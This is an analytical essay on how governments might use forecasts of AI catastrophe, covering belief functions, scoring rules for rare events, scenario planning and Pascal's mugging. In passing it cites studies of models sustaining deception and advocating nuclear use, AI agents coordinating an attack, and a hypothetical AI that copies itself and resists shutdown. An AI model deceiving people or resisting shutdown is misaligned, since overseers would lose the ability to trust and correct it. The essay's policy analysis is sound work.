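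Lohn acknowledges that some combinations give paradoxical results, citing Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). Suppose one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% certain of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. According to R Project's *Zadeh Example*, Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the fault was more in how people had modelled the situation than in the rule. In support of his view, if each doctor is treated as only 90% reliable, the belief in a tumour falls from 100% to about 1%. But this also shows how much the result can depend on an analyst's judgment of the experts.

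Lohn calls the variety of possible results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts would still be putting numbers on something unknowable, and that they have more practice with probabilities than with belief and plausibility. He mainly aims to communicate uncertainty more clearly, and he leaves open whether the new numbers would be more accurate.

### Why plausibility alone can't justify monitoring

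Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policy. But if plausibility were enough to justify monitoring, governments would have to monitor almost everything. Someone who knows nothing about a scenario has the triplet [0, 0, 1], which makes it 100% plausible. An AI catastrophe that begins on a Monday is then 100% plausible, and so is one that begins on any other day. The probabilities for the seven days can't add up to more than 100%, but the plausibilities can, so plausibilities don't help a government divide its budget. Research can also lower a scenario's plausibility by finding evidence against it, so ranking scenarios by plausibility would leave unstudied ones at the top.

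Plausibility is more useful for ruling actions out. If a scenario's plausibility is below an action's decision threshold, the action isn't worthwhile, however someone treats their ignorance. If the belief is above the threshold, the action is worthwhile. So a bet that needs a 10% chance of the six-sided die landing on a star is a good one, even though half the faces are hidden.

With the thousand-sided die, a threshold of 10%, the one for restriction in the worked example, lies between the belief of 0.1% and the plausibility of 99.7%. The decision then depends on an attitude to ignorance. *Application of belief functions to medical image segmentation* (2022) gives the formulas for the two extremes, in which all the ignorance turns out as badly or as well as it could. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews the possibilities in between. One is the Hurwicz rule, which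 gives the worst case a weight α, called the pessimism index, and the best case the rest. For a single catastrophe, this amounts to acting on a probability of

C + αI.

| Treatment of ignorance | Probability to act on | Is restriction justified at 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Best case (α = 0) | 0.1% | No |
| Weighted, with α = 5% | 5.1% | No |
| Lohn's formula, C/(C + N) | 25% | Yes |
| Equal split between catastrophe and no catastrophe | 49.9% | Yes |
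| Worst case (α = 100%) | 99.7% | Yes |

(Lohn writes in a footnote that ignorance is in effect a starting probability of 50%, but his formula leaves ignorance out. An equal split would give 49.9% here, not 25%.)

The restriction becomes worthwhile at a pessimism index of about 9.9%, nearly equal to the 10% threshold, because the evidence has almost no effect on the result. Asking ministers how pessimistic they are is therefore almost the same as asking for their p(doom).

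The illustrative monitor is useful only at probabilities between about 0.7% and 35%, which corresponds to a pessimism index between about 0.6% and 35%. Ministers who assumed the worst would skip the monitor and impose the restriction at once. So in this example, the view that a plausible scenario deserves monitoring but not yet restriction requires fairly mild pessimism.

The worst-case rule can also lead to the opposite of what its supporters want. So far the example has assumed that the restriction halves the risk. If governments are just as ignorant about whether it works, the worst case is that they pay $0.5 trillion and the catastrophe happens anyway. That is worse than the worst case of doing nothing, so governments following the rule would do nothing.

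The result of splitting the ignorance equally depends on how people list the outcomes. If they replace "catastrophe" with "biological catastrophe" and "other catastrophe", two-thirds of the ignorance goes to catastrophe and its probability rises from 49.9% to 66.5%. Denœux gives the example of an investor who divides one economic scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars. This doesn't affect the returns, but it changes which shares the rule recommends. He reports a proof by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that, under some conditions that seem reasonable, a choice made in complete ignorance should depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. This supports the Hurwicz rule but doesn't provide a value for α.

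*On rho in a Decision-Theoretic Apparatus of Dempster-Shafer Theory* describes a more cautious method, which discards an option only if its best case is worse than another option's worst case. With the four-sided die, doing nothing has an expected cost of $2.5 trillion and the restriction $1.75 trillion, so the method rejects doing nothing. With the thousand-sided die, the expected cost is between $10 billion and nearly $10 trillion for doing nothing, and between $505 billion and about $5.5 trillion for the restriction. These ranges overlap, so the method can't reject either option. Lohn's triplets distinguish between these two situations, which look identical when an expert says only "25%".

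### Narrowing the list

The easiest requirement for a scenario to meet is a description of how it could happen. Anyone can invent one, so it is no reason to think the scenario more likely, but it gives investigators steps they can test. For an AI to copy itself to outside computers, for example, it would have to be able to get past security controls and pay for computing power.

Tests can then show whether AI systems have the capabilities that the path requires. Lohn mentions research in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and other research in which a model advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Such results replace some of the ignorance with a measured frequency, but only for one step of the path. Experts still don't know when a model in ordinary use would begin to deceive people, or how far leaders would defer to an AI in a nuclear crisis.

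An observed precursor is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on an artificial test. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, showed that AI agents could coordinate an attack on a real company. But governments can't wait for a precursor before they start monitoring, because monitoring is meant to find precursors. A causal path with an observable early step can be enough to justify cheap monitoring. Demonstrated capabilities and precursors can then help justify preparation or restriction, and some AI companies' safety rules already use capabilities this way.

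### Whether more evidence would help

Ignorance is a good reason to investigate only if somebody can reduce it. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes three measures of confidence in an estimate: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how much the estimate might change with new information that analysts could realistically collect. The third measure reflects whether ignorance can be reduced.

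Two decisions by American presidents show why the possibility of new information matters. In 2007, analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the programme's other parts. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and there were still ways to learn more, so George W. Bush decided not to attack it, though Israel destroyed it later that year. In 2011, senior CIA officials' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad ranged from 60% to 95%. Barack Obama had asked for more evidence the previous autumn. By spring the analysts had run out of ways to get it, and each week's delay gave the people in the compound more time to leave, so he ordered a raid. Waiting had made sense for al-Kibar, even though analysts had been surer about it and had agreed with one another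 more.

Forecasts of extinction by AI score badly on the first two measures. Their score on the third depends on the scenario. A scenario is a poor candidate for monitoring if nothing about it will become clearer for decades, however little anyone knows now, and a much better one if next year's tests could change people's minds about it.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials pay attention to these differences. They gave 223 national security officials at the National War College three hypothetical decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. They randomly varied the probability that the hostages were there and what the analysts said about each kind of confidence. The probability, how much the analysts disagreed and the scope for new information all affected support for acting. The effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed statistical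 significance.

When the analysts said further study was unlikely to change their assessment, the officials' average support for gathering more information was 4.3 out of 7 if the analysts agreed and 5.0 if they disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible way to manage uncertainty. It could also lead to pointless delay, because officials who see AI experts disagree may ask for more studies even after the experts say more studies won't help. The cases were short and imaginary, and Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against assuming the effects would be the same size in real decisions.

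In ordinary expected-value calculations, a 10% estimate has the same consequences whether it comes from careful measurement or a guess. Friedman and Zeckhauser think reliable evidence matters anyway for ethical and political reasons, because many people object to policies that cause harm without concrete justification. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on much the same idea in their argument about legitimacy.

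### Scenarios with and without numbers

People can also prepare for possible futures without giving them probabilities. In scenario planning, which the strategist Kees van der Heijden described in a 1996 book, planners write a few very different but coherent accounts of the future and ask how well their plans would work in each. Harford's advice in his story about the mainframe manufacturer was to throw away the graphs and hire a science-fiction writer. The manufacturer could also have considered one future in which companies kept buying large computers and another in which individuals bought small ones.

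A government could test a plan for shutting down AI systems against two futures, one in which three companies run all the powerful models and another in which anyone can download them. It might discover that the plan fails in the second future, which no estimate of p(doom) would have revealed. But if a plan that works in both futures costs ten times as much, the government has to decide whether the second future is likely enough to justify the expense. Scenario planning helps to find options and weaknesses, but it doesn't settle that decision.

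In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) combine stories with numbers. They are concerned about catastrophes that can't appear in any forecast because nobody has thought of them. They model their approach on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind.

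Their process for AI has several steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency adds the estimates to those for earlier scenarios and for catastrophes that have already occurred.
4. It publishes the scenario and the new total, then writes another scenario.

For example, if the underwriters expect an event that causes $2 trillion in losses once every 200 years, it adds $10 billion a year to the expected losses. Analysts who didn't use the process and noticed only a fifth of that risk would underestimate them by $8 billion a year.

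Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that a vivid story doesn't make the event seem more likely. The underwriters can reply that a terrifying scenario will almost never happen. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, this protection fails, and one exaggerated scenario could push the total over the level at which a regulator would delay or prohibit the use of AI.

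The most useful stories include points at which someone could have prevented the disaster, because these give monitors something specific to look for. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist asks an AI for a poison that is cheap to make, produces it in a laboratory and spreads it through the New York subway. Developers could watch for such requests, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the ingredients.

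Every added detail makes a story less likely. The chance of a bomb on one Atlanta street corner at one particular time is practically zero. The underwriters therefore have to estimate the risk of the whole class of events that the story represents, and define the classes so that they don't count the same risk twice.

Carpenter and colleagues discuss several other problems. Writers may focus on dramatic or familiar dangers, and terrorists could learn from what they publish. A misaligned AI might avoid the paths people had imagined, so some scenarios might have to stay secret. The mathematical model also treats catastrophes as independent, although one newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks.

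The terrorism exercise provides the least guidance on the hardest step, estimating how likely a catastrophe is. In the exercise, insurers mainly estimate how much a given attack would cost them, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover. They have no comparable records for estimating how often an AI would help someone poison a subway. In the model, underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, so the results can't show how accurate real underwriters would be. Real underwriters would also have no insurance claims with which to correct their estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened.

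## How forecasts of very unlikely events can be checked

Insurers check their estimates against the claims they later receive. Forecasters can similarly check theirs against outcomes by using a scoring rule, a formula that computes a score from the stated probability and what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no scoring rule can reveal that a forecaster greatly overestimates very rare events. If they are right, a government couldn't tell from even an excellent record whether a forecaster's 1% should have been 0.01%. This difference matters in the worked example, where the monitor is justified at 1% but not at 0.01%.

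### Two ways to grade a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. That logarithm is never positive, so the table leaves out the minus sign and shows both scores as penalties, with zero being a perfect score.

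| Forecast | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't | Logarithmic penalty if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |

Suppose one forecast gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If the event happens, the two forecasts get almost the same Brier penalty, although one was a hundred times higher. The logarithmic penalty is twice as large for the lower forecast, and each further division of the forecast by 100 adds another 4.61.

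The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, which means forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% expects a penalty of 0.056 for reporting 1% and 0.092 for reporting 0.01%. A forecaster who believes it is 0.01% expects a penalty of 0.001 for reporting 0.01% and 0.011 for reporting 1%. Reporting a probability a hundred times too low therefore raises the expected penalty nearly four times as much as reporting one a hundred times too high. Under the Brier score, the two errors raise it by the same amount.

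A forecaster can get a good Brier score by dismissing a risk. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, note that a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, a forecaster who calls it impossible scores better on average than one who says 0.3%. They suggest that the logarithmic score may be the right choice for forecasts that trigger alarms, since overconfidence could put lives at risk.

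Narayanan and Kapoor argue that uncertain forecasters should report the higher end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a wrong forecast of 0%. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The expected logarithmic penalty is 0.047 for reporting 0.01% and 0.033 for reporting 1%, so 1% is much safer. But the best report is the mean, 0.505%, with an expected penalty of 0.032. The mean is also the best report under the Brier score, which has no infinite penalty. Under either score, a forecaster who reports 1% instead of the mean can expect to do slightly worse.

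Contests can push forecasters to understate small probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that someone who wants to come first should take risks rather than report honest probabilities. For example, in a contest about 20 independent events, each with a 1% chance, a contestant who gives them all 0.01% would beat an honest rival 82% of the time, because that is the chance that none of the events happens.

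### Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim with a thought experiment in their essay AI as Normal Technology. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance, so F is the better forecaster. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better record.

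F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which are 1% of all events. On those events, F's average advantage is only on the order of 0.01 with the logarithmic score and 0.0001 with the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001 and 0.000001. Luck makes each forecaster's scores vary from one event to the next, with a variance of about 0.1, and its effect on an average score falls only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Reducing the effect of luck below F's advantage takes about 1/0.0001², or a hundred million, forecasts with the logarithmic score, and 1/0.000001², or a trillion, with the Brier score.

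This rough estimate leaves out constant factors. Including them gives about two billion and two trillion, so the test is even harder than Narayanan and Kapoor say.

But the result depends on the unusual assumption that F and G forecast different events. F might get mostly coin tosses and G mostly near-certainties, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts for such chance differences to average out. Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem by giving everyone the same questions.

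### The same test on the same questions

Narayanan and Kapoor don't calculate what would happen if F and G answered the same questions, but their other assumptions are enough to calculate it. F and G give the same forecast on 99% of the questions, so only the other 1%, the rare-event questions, affect the difference between their scores. If G's floor is f, F's average advantage in logarithmic score on a rare-event question is about f/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about f/4. With a floor of 1%, both are about 0.0025.

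After n rare-event questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025n, and its standard deviation is the square root of 0.0025n. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

n = 1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,100.

Only one question in a hundred is about a rare event, so the same test takes about 108,000 mixed questions. F usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and allowing for this raises the numbers to about 1,400 rare-event questions or 137,000 mixed ones. With the Brier score, the test takes about 820 rare-event questions or 82,000 mixed ones, instead of a trillion.

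A simpler check uses only one forecaster's record. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 298 independent events and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99 to the power of 298, or 5%, so the record is evidence that the forecasts were too high. Checking a forecast of 0.01% in the same way takes about 30,000 events.

The check can miss smaller errors. If each event's true probability is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 298 events will happen, in which case the check will not reject the forecaster's estimate of 1%.

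The number of cases needed depends on the decision's threshold. Showing that a kind of event has a probability below 0.7%, the lowest at which the illustrative monitor is useful, would take 427 independent cases without such an event. It would take about 240,000 for the restriction whose threshold was one in 80,000 because every life was valued at $10 million. A record can therefore help with decisions that have fairly high thresholds long before it is large enough to help with those that depend on tiny probabilities.

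### What can go wrong with a long record

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a record of mostly everyday questions can hide bad forecasts of rare events. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers all the 5% questions perfectly but has no special skill on the others gets an average Brier penalty of about 0.125. A forecaster with no special skill on the 5% questions but moderate skill on the others gets a lower, and therefore better, penalty of about 0.1. Forecasts of rare events therefore have to be graded separately to show how well a forecaster handles them.

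Good calibration on rare events isn't enough either. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the favourites wins rather than one in ten, but the forecasts are clearly more useful. The logarithmic score reflects this, giving the second forecaster a total penalty of 3.2 and the first 5.6. Similarly, someone could be right that 1% of AI systems will cause serious accidents without knowing which ones, and that estimate would be of little help to a regulator deciding which systems to restrict.

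Mistakes in recording outcomes are a more basic problem. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for an automated method of settling forecasting questions. At a 1% error rate, a set of 30,000 questions about events with a 0.01% chance would produce about 300 false reports of an event and three true ones. G's floor of 1% would look almost exactly right, and F would score worse despite being more accurate. This problem wouldn't affect questions about human extinction, but people could easily disagree about whether an AI had caused a power cut or a bank run.

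The events also have to be independent. If 298 questions all depend on whether one war breaks out, they all resolve together if it doesn't, and the record contains little more information than a single forecast. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess about a major event can't determine the ranking.

### Lessons from earthquakes

Seismologists have more suitable data than most forecasters of rare events because they can divide a country into thousands of small cells and forecast the chance of an earthquake in each one. Serafini and colleagues ask how well the results could distinguish between two forecasts for 10,000 cells. One gives each cell a 0.1% chance, which implies ten earthquakes on average, and the other gives each cell a third of that chance, which implies about three.

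The test favours a forecast only if the difference in scores is too large for chance to explain easily. With the Brier score, the lower forecast wins if there are fewer than two earthquakes, and the higher one wins if there are more than 12. If the higher forecast is right, the test has a 21% chance of favouring it and a 79% chance of being inconclusive. The logarithmic score raises the chance of a correct result to 30%. If the lower forecast is right, either score has only about a 15% chance of favouring it. The wrong forecast almost never wins, but even with 10,000 cells, the test usually can't show which of two forecasts is right when they differ by a factor of three.

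Serafini and colleagues also found a serious fault in a score that seismologists had used, which treats forecasts as bets against one another. With three or more forecasters, the score isn't proper, so an inaccurate forecast can have a better expected score than a perfect one. It can also mislead when used to compare each forecast with a shared reference. In the test with 10,000 cells and a reference forecast of 0.5%, when the higher forecast was correct, the lower one scored better a third of the time and the higher one almost never did.

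A government testing forecasts of AI catastrophes would have far fewer cases to use. If AI developers and regulators could produce 50 comparable, independent questions a year, checking a forecast of 1% would take six years and checking one of 0.01% would take 600. For extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor's reference-class argument suggests that there may be no comparable questions. Even if a forecaster passed the 298-event test on dam failures, bank collapses and volcanic eruptions, critics could reasonably doubt that the skill carried over to superintelligent AI. The lack of comparable questions is a much bigger obstacle than the choice of scoring rule.

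### Grading only the disasters that happen

People usually ask who predicted a disaster after it happens, and this can make bad forecasters look good. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the aftermath of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced two-year sentence for the official.

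Serafini and colleagues mention one forecast, for the days before the earthquake, that gave a chance of roughly 0.1% for a strong earthquake in the area. The disaster doesn't show that this was too low, because a seismologist who issues a thousand such forecasts should expect a strong earthquake after about one of them. Judging the forecasts fairly requires also counting the other 999 or so, when no strong earthquake followed.

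Suppose that 100 independent situations each have a 1% chance of disaster, and that one disaster happens. An honest forecaster who says 1% every time gets a total logarithmic penalty of 5.6, while an alarmist who says 90% every time gets 228. But if people grade only the forecast for the disaster, the honest forecaster's penalty is 4.6 and the alarmist's is 0.1. Lerch and colleagues use the term "forecaster's dilemma" for this problem, in which always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy because people look only at the catastrophes that happened.

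Lerch and colleagues show the same effect by simulating 10,000 cases in which forecasters predict a number that is usually close to zero. One forecaster uses the available information as well as possible, another always predicts the long-run average, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the first forecaster's prediction. The table shows their average squared errors.

| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
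|---|---|---|
| Best use of the information | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme outcomes, so judging forecasters only on disasters that happened would unfairly favor those who, like the extremist, gave them the highest probability. Sorting cases by forecast avoids this problem. A fair check is to collect all the events to which someone gave a 1% probability and count how many happened, as in the 298-event test.

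With extinction, the selection works the other way, because nobody can grade a forecast after everyone has died. Forecasts will only be graded after years in which humanity survived, so a forecast of 0% will always get the best grade. A government that relied on these grades would come to trust whoever gave the lowest probabilities, whatever the true risk was.

Statisticians can give more weight to extreme events without creating the forecaster's dilemma. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) describes one method, which sets a threshold and treats every value below it as equal to the threshold. For example, a flood agency interested in rainfall above 50 millimetres could count every smaller amount as 50 in both the forecasts and the measurements, then score the forecasts for every day. This would not penalise a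 forecaster who predicted 10 millimetres on a dry day, but it would still penalise one who predicted 80 for the false alarm.

Allen and colleagues extend such methods to harm caused by several moderate events together, such as a flood after a few days of ordinary rain. Analysts could adapt this to AI forecasts, perhaps by grading forecasts of yearly deaths only on values above fifty. But the method needs a range of possible outcomes, so it wouldn't work for a yes-or-no question about extinction.

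### Grading alarms

Governments might find it more useful to grade monitors than forecasters. The most familiar measure, the share of correct answers, is almost useless for grading monitors of very rare events. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9999% of the time. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, shows that several other common measures also fail as events become rarer, because they lead to rules that always raise an alarm or never do.

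Nikolopoulos proposes a measure that leaves out how common the event is:

hit rate / (α × false-alarm rate + 1 − α).

The number α, between 0 and 1, represents how much an institution minds false alarms. The new measures ranked forecasting models consistently in simulations with event probabilities from 1% down to one in a million. With data on loan defaults, they produced sensible cut-offs of 4% to 9% probability of default.

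The illustrative monitor, which catches 80% of real cases and has a 5% false-alarm rate, scores 5.5 if α is 0.9. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the score to 7.7, while catching every real case instead would raise it to 6.9. If α is 0.5, however, catching every real case raises the score more, so an institution has to decide how much weight to give false alarms before it can rank its monitors.

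The measure can't show whether a monitor is worth running. The illustrative monitor gets the same score at a starting probability of 0.1%, where it is worth nothing, as at 1%, where it is worth $11 billion. Nikolopoulos defends leaving out the probability by arguing that, in many high-stakes settings, missing a rarer event costs more. That may be true for a bank whose regulator reacts strongly to an unexpected failure, but a $10 trillion catastrophe causes the same loss however unlikely it was.

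A monitor's false-alarm rate for AI catastrophes is easy to check, because every year without a catastrophe provides evidence about it. But nobody can observe the monitor's hit rate without real catastrophes for it to detect. Developers can plant dangerous behaviour in test systems and see whether the monitor finds it, though the result may not apply to behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

### Precursors and smaller harms

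Forecasters can also predict developments that might come before a catastrophe, such as an AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a product manager at Metaculus defends stated probabilities, arguing that they show who is consistently accurate about AI progress.

A good record on precursors may not settle the main disagreement. In the made-up example about such an AI, its discovery by 2030 would give the sceptic, who put the chance at 10%, a logarithmic penalty of 2.3, and the concerned expert, who put it at 70%, only 0.36. The expert would have earned some credit for understanding AI progress. But the discovery would also raise the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe to 0.5% and the expert's to 23%, and it wouldn't test either of those estimates. If both had given the discovery a 70% chance, they would score the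 same whether or not it happened, and their estimates of catastrophe after a discovery could still differ by a factor of 46.

Forecasts of smaller harms, such as those on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, test forecasting skill on events closer to the catastrophe itself. The number of forecasts can be misleading, though. A model that forecasts the same epidemic every week for a year makes 52 forecasts, but they can be graded against only one outcome.

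Evidence about smaller harms can more easily show that an extinction forecast is too high than that it is too low, because AI-caused extinction can't be more likely than an AI-caused event that kills at least fifty people by the same deadline. If a well-tested method put the chance of the smaller event at 2%, a forecaster who gave extinction 10% would have to explain why the method was wrong, but one who gave it one in a billion would not. The upper limit set this way is only as reliable as the assumption that future AI systems will fail in the ways that past ones did. It also rules out few extinction forecasts if smaller disasters are as likely as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks.

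### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, so organizers can pay them as soon as everyone has answered instead of waiting for the outcome. The method assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no better way to predict one another than to look for the truth themselves. If everyone expects the others to study the evidence carefully, each person's best strategy is to do the same. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this method for its long-range questions.

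Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that reciprocal scoring has worked in some real settings. When researchers used it to forecast the effects of Covid-19 policies, the results were as good as those from traditional scoring. These forecasters had infection figures and earlier policies to study, so they could independently reach similar answers from the evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth about extinction by AI, because there is so little evidence to study. If forecasters are rewarded for predicting each other's answers, one who believes the risk is 5% but expects the others to say 0.4% will earn more by saying 0.4%. The organizers would then have a good prediction of the group's opinion but would lose the one forecast that differed from it.

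The tournament's published results make this problem worse, because anyone who takes part in a similar tournament can now use them to guess what the others will say. AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor think later estimates might therefore move closer together without any new evidence about AI. They write in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. If the next group of superforecasters all say 0.4%, the organizers will need to find out how many of them were repeating the published figure from memory.

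## Whether attention to unlikely catastrophes distorts priorities

A forecast that passed every available check could still do harm if it led governments to neglect more important problems. Critics of the AI debate worry that enormous stakes can seem to justify anything, and that people react to how horrible an outcome is and forget how unlikely it is. They also worry that more likely dangers get less attention as a result, and that watching for many unlikely events produces mostly false alarms.

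### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational even if God probably doesn't exist. A believer gives up something finite, such as some pleasures, but the reward if God exists is infinite. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so the size of the probability makes no difference.

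Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. In their first AI as Normal Technology essay, they write that some people count all the lives that might ever exist, which makes extinction almost infinitely bad and preventing it everyone's top priority at all times. An old objection to Pascal also applies here. There might be a god who punishes believers forever, so belief could bring infinite harm as well as infinite reward, and the calculation gives no answer. Halting AI likewise has some tiny chance of causing extinction, for example by preventing the invention of a drug that would have stopped a pandemic.

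The problem also arises with finite rewards. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who offers Pascal a huge reward the next day in exchange for his wallet. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will give him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 days, which is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal lowers his probability estimate, the mugger can promise a larger reward.

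One solution is to ignore probabilities below a cut-off. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. According to the mortality tables he used, this was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, and he observed that healthy men of that age don't worry about it.

Buffon wanted to explain why people would pay so little to play the St Petersburg game. In one version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each outcome adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4), and the number of outcomes is unlimited, so the expected winnings are infinite. But a player who ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 10,000 counts only the first 13 and values the game at $13.

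Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people who always maximize expected value will needlessly end up poor in cases like the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, so they should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. His own cut-off is about one in two quadrillion. At that threshold, the St Petersburg game would be worth about $50, and Pascal could refuse to give the mugger his wallet.

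A probability cut-off can lead people to ignore large risks that are made up of many small ones. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day, so a regulator who ignored any risk below 1 in 10,000 per flight could ignore nearly ten crashes a day. People can also bring almost any risk under a cut-off by dividing it up. A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 1 in 36,500 per day, which is below Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000. To avoid this, someone has to decide which risks to add together before applying the cut-off, and the cut-off provides no basis for that decision.

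A cut-off also creates a sudden jump. With eight billion lives at stake, a probability just above 1 in 10,000 means about 800,000 expected deaths, while one just below it is treated as zero. Monton's cut-off reduces these problems because it is so low that a 10% risk would have to be divided into about 200 trillion pieces for each to fall below it. But it is also too low to rule out any of the estimates in the debate about AI.

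### Whether the estimates of AI risk are tiny

Even Buffon's cut-off wouldn't exclude most of these estimates. An estimate of 0.1% is ten times his cut-off, and 10% is a thousand times. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% would fall below it. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) likewise replies to the mugging objection that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster "are very far from tiny".

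Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that these estimates are guesses and that the true probability might be 1 in a million. But even a 1% chance that the true probability is 1% would keep the overall probability at about 1 in 10,000.

Price thinks people should take a risk seriously at a lower probability if the potential damage is greater. He estimates that about one in ten million commercial flights has a serious accident, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Nobody could show from AI's record alone that it met this standard. The test that needed 298 uneventful cases to reject a probability of 1% would need about 30 million to reject a probability of one in ten million.

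The result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Price puts it on people who dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing it could kill so many people, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both practices are sensible. Monitoring AI is more like examining a patient, and restricting it is more like convicting a defendant. A government could therefore accept Price's burden of proof for monitoring and something closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's for restrictions.

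Rough estimates can still show that a risk is far above an acceptable level. Price discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trials to go on, but a true figure of 1 in 50 or 1 in 200 would have made little difference. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights.

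Even when the probability of a catastrophe is not tiny, the probability that a particular action would prevent it can be. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a research project would remove a ten-thousandth of that risk, the project has a one in a million chance of saving everyone, or 8,000 lives in expectation. But nobody can check the estimate of the project's effect, and someone could just as easily put the chance at one in a billion.

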